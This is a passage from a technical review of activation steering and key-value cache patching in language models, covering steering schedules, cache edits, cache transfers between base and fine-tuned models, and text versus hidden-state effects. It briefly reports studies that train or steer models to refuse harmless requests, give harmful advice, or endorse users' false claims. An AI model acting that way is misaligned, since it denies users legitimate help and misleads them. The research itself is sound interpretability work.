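On the long mathematics prompts, full-sequence steering did better on the two smaller models. The prompt-only vector rarely introduced the concept, scoring 0.330 on Gemma2-2B, against 1.184 for the full sequence. One likely reason is that the edit was diluted in longer prompts. The training prompts for the Gemma models averaged 17 tokens, so four edited tokens made up almost a quarter of the prompt, but they make up only 0.4% of a 1,000-token prompt. On Qwen2.5-32B, the concept scores were nearly equal (1.016 and 1.024), and the prompt-only vector did better because the model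 followed the instruction better.

### Strength, duration and timing

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, include the schedule missing from that comparison, with the vector added only to generated tokens. They set the maximum strength for each schedule at the smallest value where most outputs began to turn into nonsense:

| Steered positions | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama 2 7B Chat |
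|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The strongest steering the models tolerated was the same at all generated tokens as at a single prompt token, so damage doesn't simply increase with the number of edits. Changing all the prompt tokens was far more harmful, perhaps because no intact version of the question remained for the model to use. The answers stopped at 32 tokens, so the experiment couldn't detect damage that takes hundreds of tokens to build up. The maximum tolerated strength also doesn't show how well each schedule produces the concept at lower strengths.

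To test duration more directly, Zhu and Zhu kept the same direction and layer but varied how many tokens they steered, starting from the last prompt token. On OLMo 3 7B, they measured refusal of harmful requests and accuracy on a general knowledge test. For each duration, they chose the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's original accuracy. A short intervention gave most of the control of steering every token and reduced accuracy less. Longer interventions added a little control but reduced accuracy more.

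This pattern held fairly well across four models and five tasks, although steering every token sometimes gave stronger control. Two of the tasks concerned the format of a final answer after a stretch of reasoning, so edits to one or five tokens could affect text written long afterwards. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that they can't tell whether the altered cache or the words the model wrote caused these later effects. The strengths they tried were also a factor of ten apart (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10), so the best available strength may have suited some durations better than others.

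A timing sweep edits a single step and varies which one, so it tests something different from repeating the edit at every token. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to make models reason step by step when the prompt asked for only the answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Raising one feature at the first generation step increased Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the full GSM8K set of school mathematics problems from 24.5% to 73.3%. Explicitly asking the model to reason gave 79.3%.

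In the sweep, earlier edits worked better. With the single feature, the benefit dropped sharply after the first step and soon almost disappeared, but with ten features raised together, it faded gradually. The first-step edit made "Let" the most likely opening word, whereas the unsteered model favoured numbers and symbols. Since that edit changes the first word, it acts at the last prompt position, before any decode step in the sense used here.

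The sweep doesn't show that only the first step determines whether the model reasons. Direct answers averaged 17 tokens on this benchmark, and some responses to direct prompts end after about three. A late edit may fail because the model has already written its answer. He and colleagues also selected the features by their activity at the first generation step, which favours that step. A sweep over longer answers, with features selected separately for each step, would be a fairer test of timing.

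### Leaving the prompt cache alone

An experimenter interested in how a model uses its prompt while writing can intervene only at generation time. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* does this for programs with misleading names and useless extra code. Starting from the last prompt token, it shifts attention at each step towards the parts of the program that link its inputs to its output:

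$$\tilde{A}(k) \propto A(k)\,(p_k + \varepsilon)^{\beta}.$$

Here $A(k)$ is the original attention to position $k$, $p_k$ is the estimated relevance of that position, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The method changes only a band of late layers, and about a quarter of the heads in each. It does not change the stored keys and values for the rest of the prompt.

In one study, reweighting attention at each generated token, without changing the prompt cache, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at predicting the outputs of one set of obfuscated Java programs from 64.0% to 77.4%, slightly above its 76.5% on the original programs. DeepSeek-6.7B improved less on another set, from 66.9% to 70.3%, and remained below its 79.0% on the original programs. Repeated intervention during an answer therefore doesn't have to damage a model. The type of edit may matter, because reweighting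 attention only changes the mixture of existing value vectors, while adding a large vector can produce activations that the model rarely encounters. The study doesn't compare this schedule with one that also changes the prompt, so it doesn't show that leaving the prompt cache unchanged caused the improvement.

### What carries over to patching

Steering and patching affect generation through the same paths, so patching at every step can damage the text as steering does. If patching a component at every step makes the model fail a task, the component may have mattered for the task, or the repeated replacements may have disrupted the writing. A placebo patch helps distinguish these explanations only if it follows the same schedule, with the same number of edits, because the effect of a placebo at one step is weak evidence of the damage from patching at 500.

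The positions where steering works best may not show where the model normally does the relevant computation. Bao and colleagues trained their vectors to produce a concept, so the vectors can work through states that the model never reaches on its own. Their success at four prompt tokens doesn't show that the model normally stores the concept there. Patching is better suited to localising computation because it copies activations that the model computed. The size of the patch also comes from the source run. If the experimenter scales up the copied difference until the output changes, the experiment is closer to steering.

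An early edit can have a larger effect than a later patch at the step where the model does the calculation, because the early edit has more text left to influence. Experimenters can reduce this bias by scoring the same number of tokens after each patch instead of the whole remaining answer. In a long calculation, they could patch just before each intermediate result and check whether that result changes.

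## What changes when the key-value cache itself is patched?

Cache patching lets an experimenter edit one layer's stored keys and values without editing the layers above, and the edit stays in the cache for the rest of the answer. However, other entries the model computed before the edit keep their old content, so the result depends heavily on when the edit is made.

### Which entries does a patch reach?

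Suppose the model has only four layers and the prompt is "The Colosseum is located in". A patch to a layer's output changes entries only in the layers above it. The table lists the entries that differ from the unpatched run when decoding starts, for four interventions at position 2 ("Colosseum"):

| Intervention at position 2 | Changed entries at position 2 | Changed entries at positions 3–5 |
|---|---|---|
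| Replace the output of layer 2 during prefill | Layers 3 and 4 | Layer 4 |
| Replace the output of layer 4 during prefill | None | None |
| Replace the layer-3 keys and values before the model processes position 3 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
| Replace the layer-3 keys and values after prefill | Layer 3 | None |

Positions 3 to 5 change one layer higher because they must first attend to the altered entry at position 2. An edit made after prefill doesn't change them because their entries have already been computed.

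Now suppose the experimenter replaces the output of layer 2 at all five positions with activations from the Louvre prompt. Layers 3 and 4 receive the same inputs as in the source run, so the logits are identical and the model writes "Paris". But the patched run's cache differs from the source run's, because layers 1 and 2 keep their Colosseum entries. At decode step 1, the model processes "Paris" at position 6, which can attend to "Colosseum" in the first two layers and to "Louvre" in the last two. In the source run, it can attend to "Louvre" in all four. The input to layer 3 at position 6 can therefore differ between the runs, which can change the second word.

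In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of patch on two small models. Their source prompt was "What is the capital of Australia?", and they patched into a run on "What language is spoken in France?" Replacing the residual stream reproduced the source's next-token distribution exactly, and the patched model answered "Canberra". This happened at all 30 layers of one model and all 24 of the other. Any correct implementation would produce this result, so it doesn't show where the model stores the question.

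Qasim and colleagues conclude that the residual stream at any depth is a complete state of the network. This holds for the next token but not for a continuation, because the vectors at one layer determine only the cache entries above it. An experimenter who also wants the source's continuation has to replace the lower entries too, or patch the token embeddings before layer 1.

### Why a late edit can have no effect

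Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, shows how editing the cache after prefill can fail. The prompt states a rule, such as that a customer may cancel an order only if its status is "pending", and then gives the status. Changing the status to "shipped" should change the model's decision from "cancel" to "deny". Li ran the prefill with the old status, updated parts of the cache, and measured how much the decision changed as a fraction of the change produced by a fresh prefill with the new status.

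On Llama-3.1-8B, replacing only the cache entries for the status itself scored −0.028, so the model behaved as if nothing had changed. Recomputing everything after the status scored 1.0. The model had evidently computed the decision during prefill and stored it at later positions, especially punctuation and line breaks. In tests on three models, transplanting the eight most influential later positions scored 0.74 to 0.79, while transplanting eight random ones scored at most 0.035. The contrast was weaker in a replication on other model families (0.95 against 0.48).

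To test whether those later entries simply held copies of the status, Li kept the status fixed and changed one word of the rule to reverse the right decision. Transplanting the later entries then carried over the whole change in the decision, while transplanting the changed word's entry carried over almost none of it. This is fairly strong evidence that the later entries hold a conclusion.

Li estimates that the status's own cache entries account for less than 1% of the decision, but this doesn't hold for every model. The same edit scored 0.137 on Mistral-7B, and a related test on Llama-3.1-70B gave 0.55. The result also depends on how much the model writes. On Qwen3-8B, editing only the status scored 0.00 when the model answered directly and 1.00 when it reasoned first, probably because it read the status again while reasoning. A cache patch that fails on a one-word answer may therefore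 work on a long one.

Deleting text from the middle of a prompt causes the same problem. *KVEraser* (2026) points out that the entries before the deleted text remain valid, but every later entry may still depend on that text. So editing one position after prefill tests only whether later tokens read that position directly. To include effects that pass through the rest of the prompt, the experimenter must edit the position before the model processes the rest, or recompute the later entries.

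### The last prompt token

If the experimenter edits the cache entry for the last prompt token, "in", after prefill, the edit can't affect the first generated word, because the pass that creates the entry also produces that word. Only later tokens can read the edit.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* solves this by adding a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt. The experimenter edits the cache entry for "in", and the model then processes the line break using the edited cache, so the edit can affect the first generated word. The unpatched run needs the same line break so that the prompts match.

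Loos and Eberle avoid the extra token by running two models on the last prompt token. They copy caches from a source model into a target model. The target processes "in" using the source's entries for positions 1 to 4, and its logits determine the first word. The source processes "in" as well, and its entry then replaces the target's. They compare three amounts of patching:

| Level | Positions with the source's entries | Model that chooses the words |
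|---|---|---|
| Prompt-minus-one | All prompt tokens except the last | Target |
| Prompt | All prompt tokens | Target |
| All | All prompt and generated tokens | Target |

At the "all" level, both models have to process every generated token. The target generates the next token using its own keys and values for the newest one, and the source's entries then replace them.

### Exchanging caches between a model and its fine-tuned version

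Loos and Eberle used these levels to study where fine-tuned behaviour arises. Fine-tuning might change how a model processes the prompt, or only how it chooses words while answering. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 tasks with LoRA, which trains small added weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Then they patched caches from each base model into its fine-tuned version, and vice versa. Because the two models read identical tokens, every position in one cache has an exact counterpart in the other.

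The tasks fall into groups of four:

| Group | Behaviours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Conventions | Answering in German; writing in lowercase; refusing harmless requests; reasoning step by step when told to give only a number |
| Dispositions | Giving harmful answers on many topics after training on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice (three tasks); endorsing users' false claims |
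| Capabilities | Extracting data into a JSON format that the prompt never describes; labelling the parts of English requests (semantic parsing); transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words phonetically (two tasks) |

They sampled 20 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.7, drawing each token from the most likely ones that together held 90% of the probability. With 43 to 150 prompts per task, each reported rate is based on 860 to 3,000 answers. They computed confidence intervals by resampling prompts, since answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. This design suits long outputs because it compares how often a behaviour occurs and doesn't require patched and unpatched texts to match word for word.

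Copying the fine-tuned cache into the base model tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and the reverse patch tests whether the fine-tuned model relies on it. The results were roughly as follows:

| | Fine-tuned model relies on its cache | Fine-tuned model does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned cache is sufficient | German, lowercase, refusal, step-by-step reasoning (Qwen models), misalignment, endorsing false claims | Step-by-step reasoning (Llama) |
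| Fine-tuned cache is insufficient | Misalignment on Qwen at prompt-minus-one | JSON, semantic parsing, Georgian and Hungarian transcription |

Most conventions transferred well to the base model even at prompt-minus-one, although lowercase on Qwen2.5 was an exception and levelled off at about 48%. Dispositions usually needed the last prompt token or the generated tokens as well. Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model never gave them with its own cache, but did so 4.8% of the time with the fine-tuned model's cache at all positions. Capabilities mostly failed to transfer, although the transcription tasks transferred partially.

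The fine-tuned cache may work much like an instruction, which would explain why German transfers and semantic parsing does not. The base model can already write German, and Loos and Eberle note that a suitable prompt could produce any of the conventions. By contrast, they picked capabilities that the base model struggles with, and the semantic-parsing labels appear only in the training data. A cache may still be able to carry a capability if it is trained for that purpose. Loos and Eberle cite work in which such caches matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, but their own result concerns the caches that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

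In the reverse direction, when the fine-tuned model used the base model's cache, conventions and dispositions mostly disappeared. Most capabilities survived, but JSON extraction and semantic parsing got worse at the "all" level. In semantic parsing, this patch made the model repeat a label or closing bracket until the end of the answer in 41% of cases on Qwen3.5, 34% on Llama and 17% on Qwen2.5. Some of the lost accuracy there probably comes from this breakdown in text generation, so it is weak evidence that the capability normally relies on the patched entries. Such loops were otherwise rare. Coherence also dropped little in the answers about conventions and false claims, which a language model gave mean scores of 97 to 99 out of 100.

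### A few template tokens carry much of the effect

Loos and Eberle extended the patched part of the cache one token at a time to find which positions were responsible. They fed the target a text that the source had generated and measured whether the target's next-token predictions were closer to those of the base model or the fine-tuned model.

On Qwen2.5, the score for several conventions and misalignment tasks rose sharply within the system prompt, at some of the chat template's formatting tokens and at the tokens that spell "Qwen". The user's message usually added little. The template tokens just before the answer raised the score again, moderately for most conventions and by a large amount for dispositions. On Qwen3.5, which has no system prompt, almost the whole shift came only when patching reached the nine template tokens before the answer.

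These tokens were the same in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning may have taught the model to store a behaviour at positions it always sees. That is plausible, but this kind of sweep shows only what patching each token adds to patching the ones before it. Once the system prompt has the source's entries, the target attends to them while processing the user's message and can carry their effect into the message's entries. The score could therefore stay flat over the user's message even if the message's entries play a part. Patching the message alone would test this more directly.

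Not every model stores a separate entry for each token. In 24 of Qwen3.5's 32 attention layers, a fixed-size recurrent state summarises all earlier tokens, and a small extra state holds inputs from the last few tokens. Loos and Eberle copied both states as they stood after the last patched position. This works for patching an unbroken stretch from the start of the text, but an experimenter can't patch only "Colosseum" in these layers.

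How much a behaviour relies on the cache also depends on how the model was trained. Loos and Eberle varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, for the German task on Qwen2.5. At every LoRA rate they tried, the fine-tuned prompt cache made the base model answer in German 78 to 97% of the time. But the reverse patch gave different results:

| LoRA learning rate | German answers from the fine-tuned model with the base prompt cache |
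|---|---|
| Up to $10^{-5}$ | Almost none |
| $10^{-4}$ | 64% |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 86% |

Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, behaved like LoRA at a learning rate about eight times higher. At the highest rate for full fine-tuning, the base model answered in German only 21% of the time when given the fine-tuned cache, even though the fine-tuned model almost always wrote German. So two models can show the same behaviour but depend on the prompt cache to very different degrees. The capability results changed less. Even at a LoRA rate of $10^{-4}$, the fine-tuned cache never enabled the base model to do semantic parsing or JSON extraction.

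### Steering with one edit to the cache

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* adds vectors to cache entries instead of replacing them. Its aim is to make models reason step by step without asking them to. The method needs $N$ pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair, $p_i^+$, contains worked examples with reasoning, and the other, $p_i^-$, contains the same examples with only the final answers. For each layer $\ell$, the experimenter records the keys $k_\ell$ and values $v_\ell$ at the last prompt token and averages the differences:

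$$S_\ell^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[k_\ell(p_i^+) - k_\ell(p_i^-)\right], \qquad S_\ell^v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[v_\ell(p_i^+) - v_\ell(p_i^-)\right].$$

For a new question, the experimenter runs the prefill and edits the corresponding token once, at every layer:

$$k_\ell^* = k_\ell + c^k S_\ell^k, \qquad v_\ell^* = v_\ell + c^v S_\ell^v.$$

The coefficients $c^k$ and $c^v$ set the strength of the key and value edits. The key edit changes how much attention later tokens pay to the edited position. It multiplies the position's unnormalised attention weight by $\exp(c^k\, q \cdot S_\ell^k / \sqrt{d})$, where $q$ is the query and $d$ is the key dimension. The value edit changes what later tokens receive from that position, in proportion to the attention they pay to it.

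The edit clearly changed the form of the answers. The average answer grew from 156 to 297 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 74 to 294 for SmolLM2-360M, the smallest model. The effect on accuracy was less consistent. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over six models, on four benchmarks: science questions (ARC-Challenge), school mathematics (GSM8K), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and physical common sense (PIQA).

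| Benchmark | Greedy: average change | Greedy: models that got worse | Sampling: average change | Sampling: models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +2.6 | 0 of 6 | +1.4 | 1 of 6 |
| GSM8K | +0.1 | 2 of 6 | −0.4 | 5 of 6 |
| CommonsenseQA | +1.0 | 1 of 6 | −0.5 | 3 of 6 |
| PIQA | +1.6 | 1 of 6 | +2.0 | 1 of 6 |

Accuracy fell in 4 of the 24 greedy comparisons and 10 of the 24 sampling comparisons, although the study describes its gains as consistent. Many of the changes were small compared with the variation between samples. Accuracy hardly improved on school mathematics, where step-by-step reasoning ought to help. Results were more encouraging on the larger Llama-3.1-70B, where accuracy rose from 66.2% to 73.6% on a subset of harder mathematics problems.

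Under greedy decoding, cache steering beat activation steering in 19 of 24 comparisons. But cache steering changed one prompt token at every layer, while activation steering changed every new token at one layer, so the comparison can't show whether editing the cache caused the advantage.

### Does a single cache edit avoid compounding?

According to the study, cache steering avoids the build-up that can make activation steering unstable. This is correct at the edited position. If the experimenter edits the cache entries for "in" at all four layers of the small model, the layer-2 edit doesn't alter the layer-3 entry, because the model has already computed that entry. The experimenter also makes no further edits while the model generates text.

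But the effect of a single patch can still grow. Suppose the patch edits one cache entry in each of layers 1 to 4. The next token attends to the edited entry in layer 1, carries the result into layer 2, and attends to another edited entry there. After layer 4, its residual stream combines the effects of all four edits. Its own keys and values in layers 2 to 4 also change, and later tokens attend to these as well as to the original edited entries.

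The generated words also influence what the model writes next. In the three examples that the study prints for Llama-3.2-1B on ARC-Challenge, each unsteered answer opens by naming an option, while each steered answer opens with "To understand" or "To solve". A long explanation is likely to follow either of these steered openings, whatever the cache contains.

The study steered SmolLM2-360M with vectors from five styles of reasoning. Three styles worked well, appearing in 90 to 95% of answers. In a fourth, answers were supposed to state a strategy and then carry it out. Every answer began with "Strategy:", but about half then repeated the word in a loop. The study attributes this to excessive strength, probably correctly, which would mean that even an edit made only once can be strong enough to make the text repeat itself. Too much strength also reduced accuracy on ARC-Challenge, where Llama-3.2-1B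 dropped below 52% when the value coefficient went above 8, compared with 53.7% without steering.

### Transplanting the cache at filler tokens

Cache patching is especially useful at tokens whose text carries no information. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots between a question and its answer. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", this raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. The model wrote no reasoning, so any intermediate results it computed at the dots had to be in its activations.

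Brauer and colleagues tested cache patching on pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the cache entries for 100 dots from the run on one question into the run on the other, leaving the entries for the second question itself unchanged. The final "Answer:" came after the dots, so the model could read the new entries before choosing its first token. Over 500 pairs, the source question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the candidate tokens. The model gave that answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of those where, before patching, it had answered the source question correctly and the patched question wrongly.

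A similar test used small systems of equations, where the model has to compute the intermediate value and can't recall it as a fact. Across 409 pairs, the source's answer rose from rank 236 to 15. The patch changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases but produced the source's answer in only 6.4%, so most changes led to some other answer. The rise in rank still suggests that the patch did more than damage the computation, since random damage wouldn't be expected to raise one particular answer that far. The partial success makes sense because the original question stayed in the cache, where the model could still read it.

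A third task asked for the sum of two facts, such as two atomic numbers. Brauer and colleagues had found that the first number was readable from the activations at some dots and the second at others. When the two questions differed in the first number, transplanting all the dots raised the source's answer by 70 ranks. Transplanting only the 12 positions where that number was readable raised it by 65, while transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12 and never produced the source's answer. For the second number, transplanting 16 positions gave 85% of the full effect. Different dots therefore hold different parts of the calculation, even though their text is identical.

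### Keys, values and layers

Most of these experiments move the keys and values together, although they have different roles and depend on position differently. Many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position in the text, but don't rotate the values. If an experimenter moves an entry from position 6 to position 5, the key still has the rotation for position 6 and needs correcting. When Li moved a stored block of text to a new place in the prompt, the model's decision agreed with that of a full recomputation 78% of the time with corrected keys, but only 18% of the time without the correction.

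In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which layers of the cache carry a persona. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer as a terse nurse, then overwrote its cache after every step with entries from a separate run in which it answered as an anxious programmer. They used the programmer's typical phrases, such as "um" and "oh no", as markers of that persona, and the proportion of distinct words in an answer to check for repetition.

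| Replaced layers | Programmer markers per 100 words | Proportion of distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| Early (1–8) | 0.3 | not given |
| Middle (9–20) | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Late (21–31) | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | 24.8 | 0.65 |

Replacing the middle layers transferred the style with the least repetition. Replacing all layers produced more markers, but also text such as "three months, three months, three months", possibly because the copied cache came from a separate answer and held entries for words the patched model had never written. Sun and colleagues also ran a control in which both caches were computed from the same words. Replacing the middle, late or all layers still moved the model's hidden state towards the programmer.

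The evidence is limited to one pair of personas and one question, with ten answers of up to 50 tokens per condition. Hesitation and repetition are among the markers of the programmer's style, so a damaged answer that repeats "oh" can score as a successful transfer.

Sun and colleagues report that the patched values moved further towards the target persona than the keys did, with a gap of 0.89 against 0.38 on a similarity measure in the middle layers. But they replaced both, so the figures measure how much the copied vectors differed and are weak evidence of whether the keys or the values changed the answer. Testing this would require patching each separately. Loos and Eberle cite a study by Lin and colleagues, who reused a base model's cache in its instruction-tuned version and found that the values mattered more than the keys. That may not hold for other behaviours, particularly if the important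 change is in which positions later tokens attend to.

### How long does the prompt cache matter?

A patch to the prompt cache stays in place for the whole answer, but its direct effect may weaken as the text grows. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave models two different prompts followed by the same continuation and compared their hidden states. The difference after $t$ continuation tokens was roughly proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$. In trained models, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers, so the difference fell by a factor of 3.5 to 5 between the 10th token and the 100th. If a model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the prompt's share would fall faster, with $\alpha = 1$.

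Xiang also proves that, under certain assumptions, the prompt's influence on the next token eventually vanishes if the continuation is fixed. One assumption is that attention scores stay within fixed limits, so a head can't keep concentrating on one prompt token as the text grows indefinitely, though it still can in an answer of ordinary length. A model might write 500 tokens that barely depend on the prompt and then retrieve a name or number from it. The gradual average decline in the prompt's influence therefore doesn't identify a point after which an experimenter can safely ignore the prompt cache. In Li's experiment with reasoning, for example, the model used the edited status only after it had started to write.

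## Does the effect travel through the written words or the hidden state?

A patch can continue to affect a text through the words already written, even after the patch and its changes to the cache have been removed. Suppose that patching the last prompt token raises the probability that the Colosseum prompt continues with "Paris" from 5% to 60%, with "Rome" as the only alternative. The experimenter then removes the patch and restores the unpatched cache entries. If the model next writes "France" 80% of the time after "Paris" and 1% of the time after "Rome", the patch has raised the probability of "France" from about 5% to about 48%, although it is no longer active when the model writes that word. "France" may then lead to a sentence about the Seine, and that sentence to one about the Louvre.

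This compounding happens because each generated word becomes input for the next. In a single run, the patch can act through the words only if it changes at least one of them. If the patched model still outputs "Rome", it has the same input as the unpatched model, and any later difference must come through the cache. So an experimenter who gets a paragraph about Paris can't tell from the text alone whether the patch changed what the model stores about the landmark or only changed one word that the rest then followed.

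### Separating the two channels

In a causal graph of this situation, one arrow runs from the patch to the words the model writes and another from the patch to the cache. Both the words and the cache then have an arrow to the later prediction:

$$\text{patch} \to \text{words} \to \text{prediction}, \qquad \text{patch} \to \text{cache} \to \text{prediction}.$$

The written words and the hidden state are both mediators, the statistical term for intermediate variables that carry an effect. They are harder to separate than they look in the graph, because the model reads its earlier words only through the cache, so a new word also changes the cache. A workable definition of the text channel is the effect the new words have on a model that processes them without the patch. The hidden-state channel is then the difference the patch still makes when the words are the same.

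The cache also influences which words come next. A patch may change only the cache for 29 words and then change the 30th word, after which part of its effect travels through the text. How much of the effect travels through the text rather than the cache therefore depends on where in the text the experimenter measures.

Let $y$ be the unpatched text and $y'$ the patched text. Let $c$ stand for a cache that the model computes without the patch, and $c'$ for one that it computes with the patch. If $m$ is the measured outcome, the total effect splits into two parts:

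$$m(y',c') - m(y,c) = \underbrace{m(y',c) - m(y,c)}_{\text{text effect}} + \underbrace{m(y',c') - m(y',c)}_{\text{hidden-state effect}}.$$

The outcome has to mean the same thing after both texts. One way to ensure this is to append the same unfinished sentence to each, such as "The river in this city is the", and compare the logits of "Seine" and "Tiber". With made-up scores, the four combinations might look like this:

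| Text | Cache | How to obtain the combination | Score $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched, $y$ | Without patch, $c$ | Generate normally | 0 |
| Patched, $y'$ | Without patch, $c$ | Feed the patched run's text to the model with the patch off | 0.6 |
| Unpatched, $y$ | With patch, $c'$ | Feed the unpatched text to the model with the patch on | 0.3 |
| Patched, $y'$ | With patch, $c'$ | Generate with the patch and keep the cache | 1.0 |

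By the formula, the text effect is 0.6 and the hidden-state effect is 0.4. But the experimenter could equally well change the cache first. The hidden-state effect is then $m(y,c') - m(y,c) = 0.3$, and the text effect is $m(y',c') - m(y,c') = 0.7$. Both splits add up to 1.0. They differ by the interaction,

$$m(y',c') - m(y',c) - m(y,c') + m(y,c) = 0.1,$$

which is the extra effect of having the patched words and the patched cache together. Perhaps the model uses a stored trace of the Louvre more when the text also mentions Paris. Neither order is the correct one, so a claim that "40% of the effect is hidden" needs to say which text the model was reading.

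The control in the second row of the table takes only one extra pass over existing text. If the score hardly changes when the model reprocesses the patched text without the patch, the effect travels through the words. The same control could show whether the late effects that Zhu and Zhu found came through the cache or the words. Feeding in the original token IDs avoids a mismatch, because a tokenizer may split the printed text differently the second time. With a self-patch, the original and reprocessed caches should give the same score, apart from rounding.

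The third row takes more work. For prompt-only patching, the experimenter runs the patched prefill and then feeds in the unpatched answer. For patching at generated positions, the experimenter again has to find replacement activations that fit the words, a problem that steering avoids.

### Steering some turns and measuring a later choice

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran two steering experiments that together cover all four combinations. They built a steering vector from passages about positive and negative emotional states and added it at the middle layer, at doses from −1 (strongly negative) to 1 (strongly positive). A dose of −1 or 1 was roughly the strongest that still left the text coherent.

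In each session of the first experiment, the model received two meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Over 12 turns, it wrote a few sentences about its experience in each zone six times. Berg and Kaiser chose one zone at random and switched the steering on for the turns about it, including the prompts. For the other zone's turns, and for a final question about which zone to continue in, the steering was off. They measured

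$$m = \log p(\text{steered zone}) - \log p(\text{other zone}).$$

They measured this choice margin once with the cache left over from generation and once after reprocessing the whole transcript without steering. In OLMo-2-32B, over 300 sessions, the reprocessed transcripts still moved the margin in the direction of the dose, so the words alone had an effect. The margin generally moved further with the original cache.

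That extra movement might have depended on the emotional words already in the text, so in the second experiment the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the same text through the model at different doses, steering only during one zone's turns and again switching steering off for the choice. Over 160 sessions, a higher dose again moved the margin towards the steered zone, by a similar amount. Since every visible token was the same at every dose, the words could not have caused this shift.

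Random vectors of the same length (eight in the first experiment and 24 in the second) had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Three meaningful directions (indoor/outdoor, large/small and fast/slow) also had smaller effects than the emotional direction in the five models with a clear hidden-state effect.

Berg and Kaiser show the average effects mainly as graphs but print one session from the second experiment in full. The unsteered text described one zone as warm and scented with vanilla and the other as sterile. Without steering, the margin already favoured the warm zone by 1.78 nats (units of natural logarithm), or odds of about 6 to 1. Steering that zone's turns raised the margin to 3.53 nats, or about 34 to 1. The model named the same zone both times, so a count of its choices would not have shown the change. The session also shows why to compare two caches for the same text, since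 the descriptions can favour one zone for reasons unrelated to the steering.

One experiment measures the hidden-state effect with steered text and the other with unsteered text, so the difference between them estimates the interaction between text and hidden state. In a comparison with 40 matched runs per model, the two estimates differed detectably in three of seven models, by 11 to 16% of the effect. The order of subtraction therefore matters fairly little for this task. It may matter more in other tasks, particularly if the patched text changes which earlier tokens the model attends to.

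Berg and Kaiser also set the two channels against each other. They took text written under one dose and reprocessed it with the sign of the vector reversed, in 60 runs per model and dose. This could reverse the choice, so that the model chose the other zone over the one with pleasant descriptions. The hidden state can evidently outweigh the words, at least at doses this strong.

### Models and questions without a clear effect

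The hidden-state effect wasn't robust in two of the seven models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. The pattern seen in OLMo-2-32B appeared in four of the other six models with unsteered text, but in only three with steered text.

The result also depended on the question. When the final prompt asked which zone to avoid, the effect changed sign, as expected, in every model that had shown one. Averaged over the two questions, with the sign of the second reversed, the effect of the emotional direction was larger than that of any of the 24 random directions in all seven models. The effect shrank at the largest doses in Gemma-3-27B. In Qwen3-32B, the averaged effect came entirely from the question about avoiding, so a cache can hold a trace that one question doesn't reveal. A null result on one outcome is therefore weak evidence that nothing persisted.

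Berg and Kaiser ran further tests to narrow down what the cache carries. To check whether steering had damaged the model's record of the descriptions, they asked for a word-for-word copy of the first passage about a zone. Accuracy stayed about the same in five models but fell at high doses in Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. Even without the descriptions, when each turn contained only the zone's label and an empty reply, the effect was larger than for any of the 24 random directions in every model except Gemma-3-27B.

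Berg and Kaiser also replaced the keys and the values separately. Keys carried most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, values carried most of it in Qwen3-14B, and both contributed in OLMo-2-32B. There seems to be no general rule, so an experimenter who copies only the values may miss most of the effect in some models.

The strength of the effect through the text depends on the model reading it as well as on the text itself. Berg and Kaiser gave four training stages of OLMo-2-32B identical transcripts and the same steering vector. The effects through the text and the hidden state were both weak in the base model, grew with fine-tuning, and came close to their final strength after training on preferences between answers. Measuring the text effect by giving the patched text to a different model could therefore misestimate its size.

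These experiments show that both the written words and the hidden state can affect a later choice, but not how much each would contribute in an ordinary long answer. Steering covered every token in half of the turns, far more than most patches change. Even in the turns without steering, the later layers could attend to steered entries and pass on some of their content, and the hidden-state effect includes that indirect route.

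### Feeding in the same digit

A finer test measures the next token after an edit ends, while both runs receive the same word as input. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) did this with sums and differences in Gemma4-12B-it, which writes numbers one digit at a time. At layer 43 of 48, at the last prompt token, the paper found 22 directions in the residual stream that largely control the answer. Replacing the activation along these directions with values from another problem usually made the model give that problem's answer.

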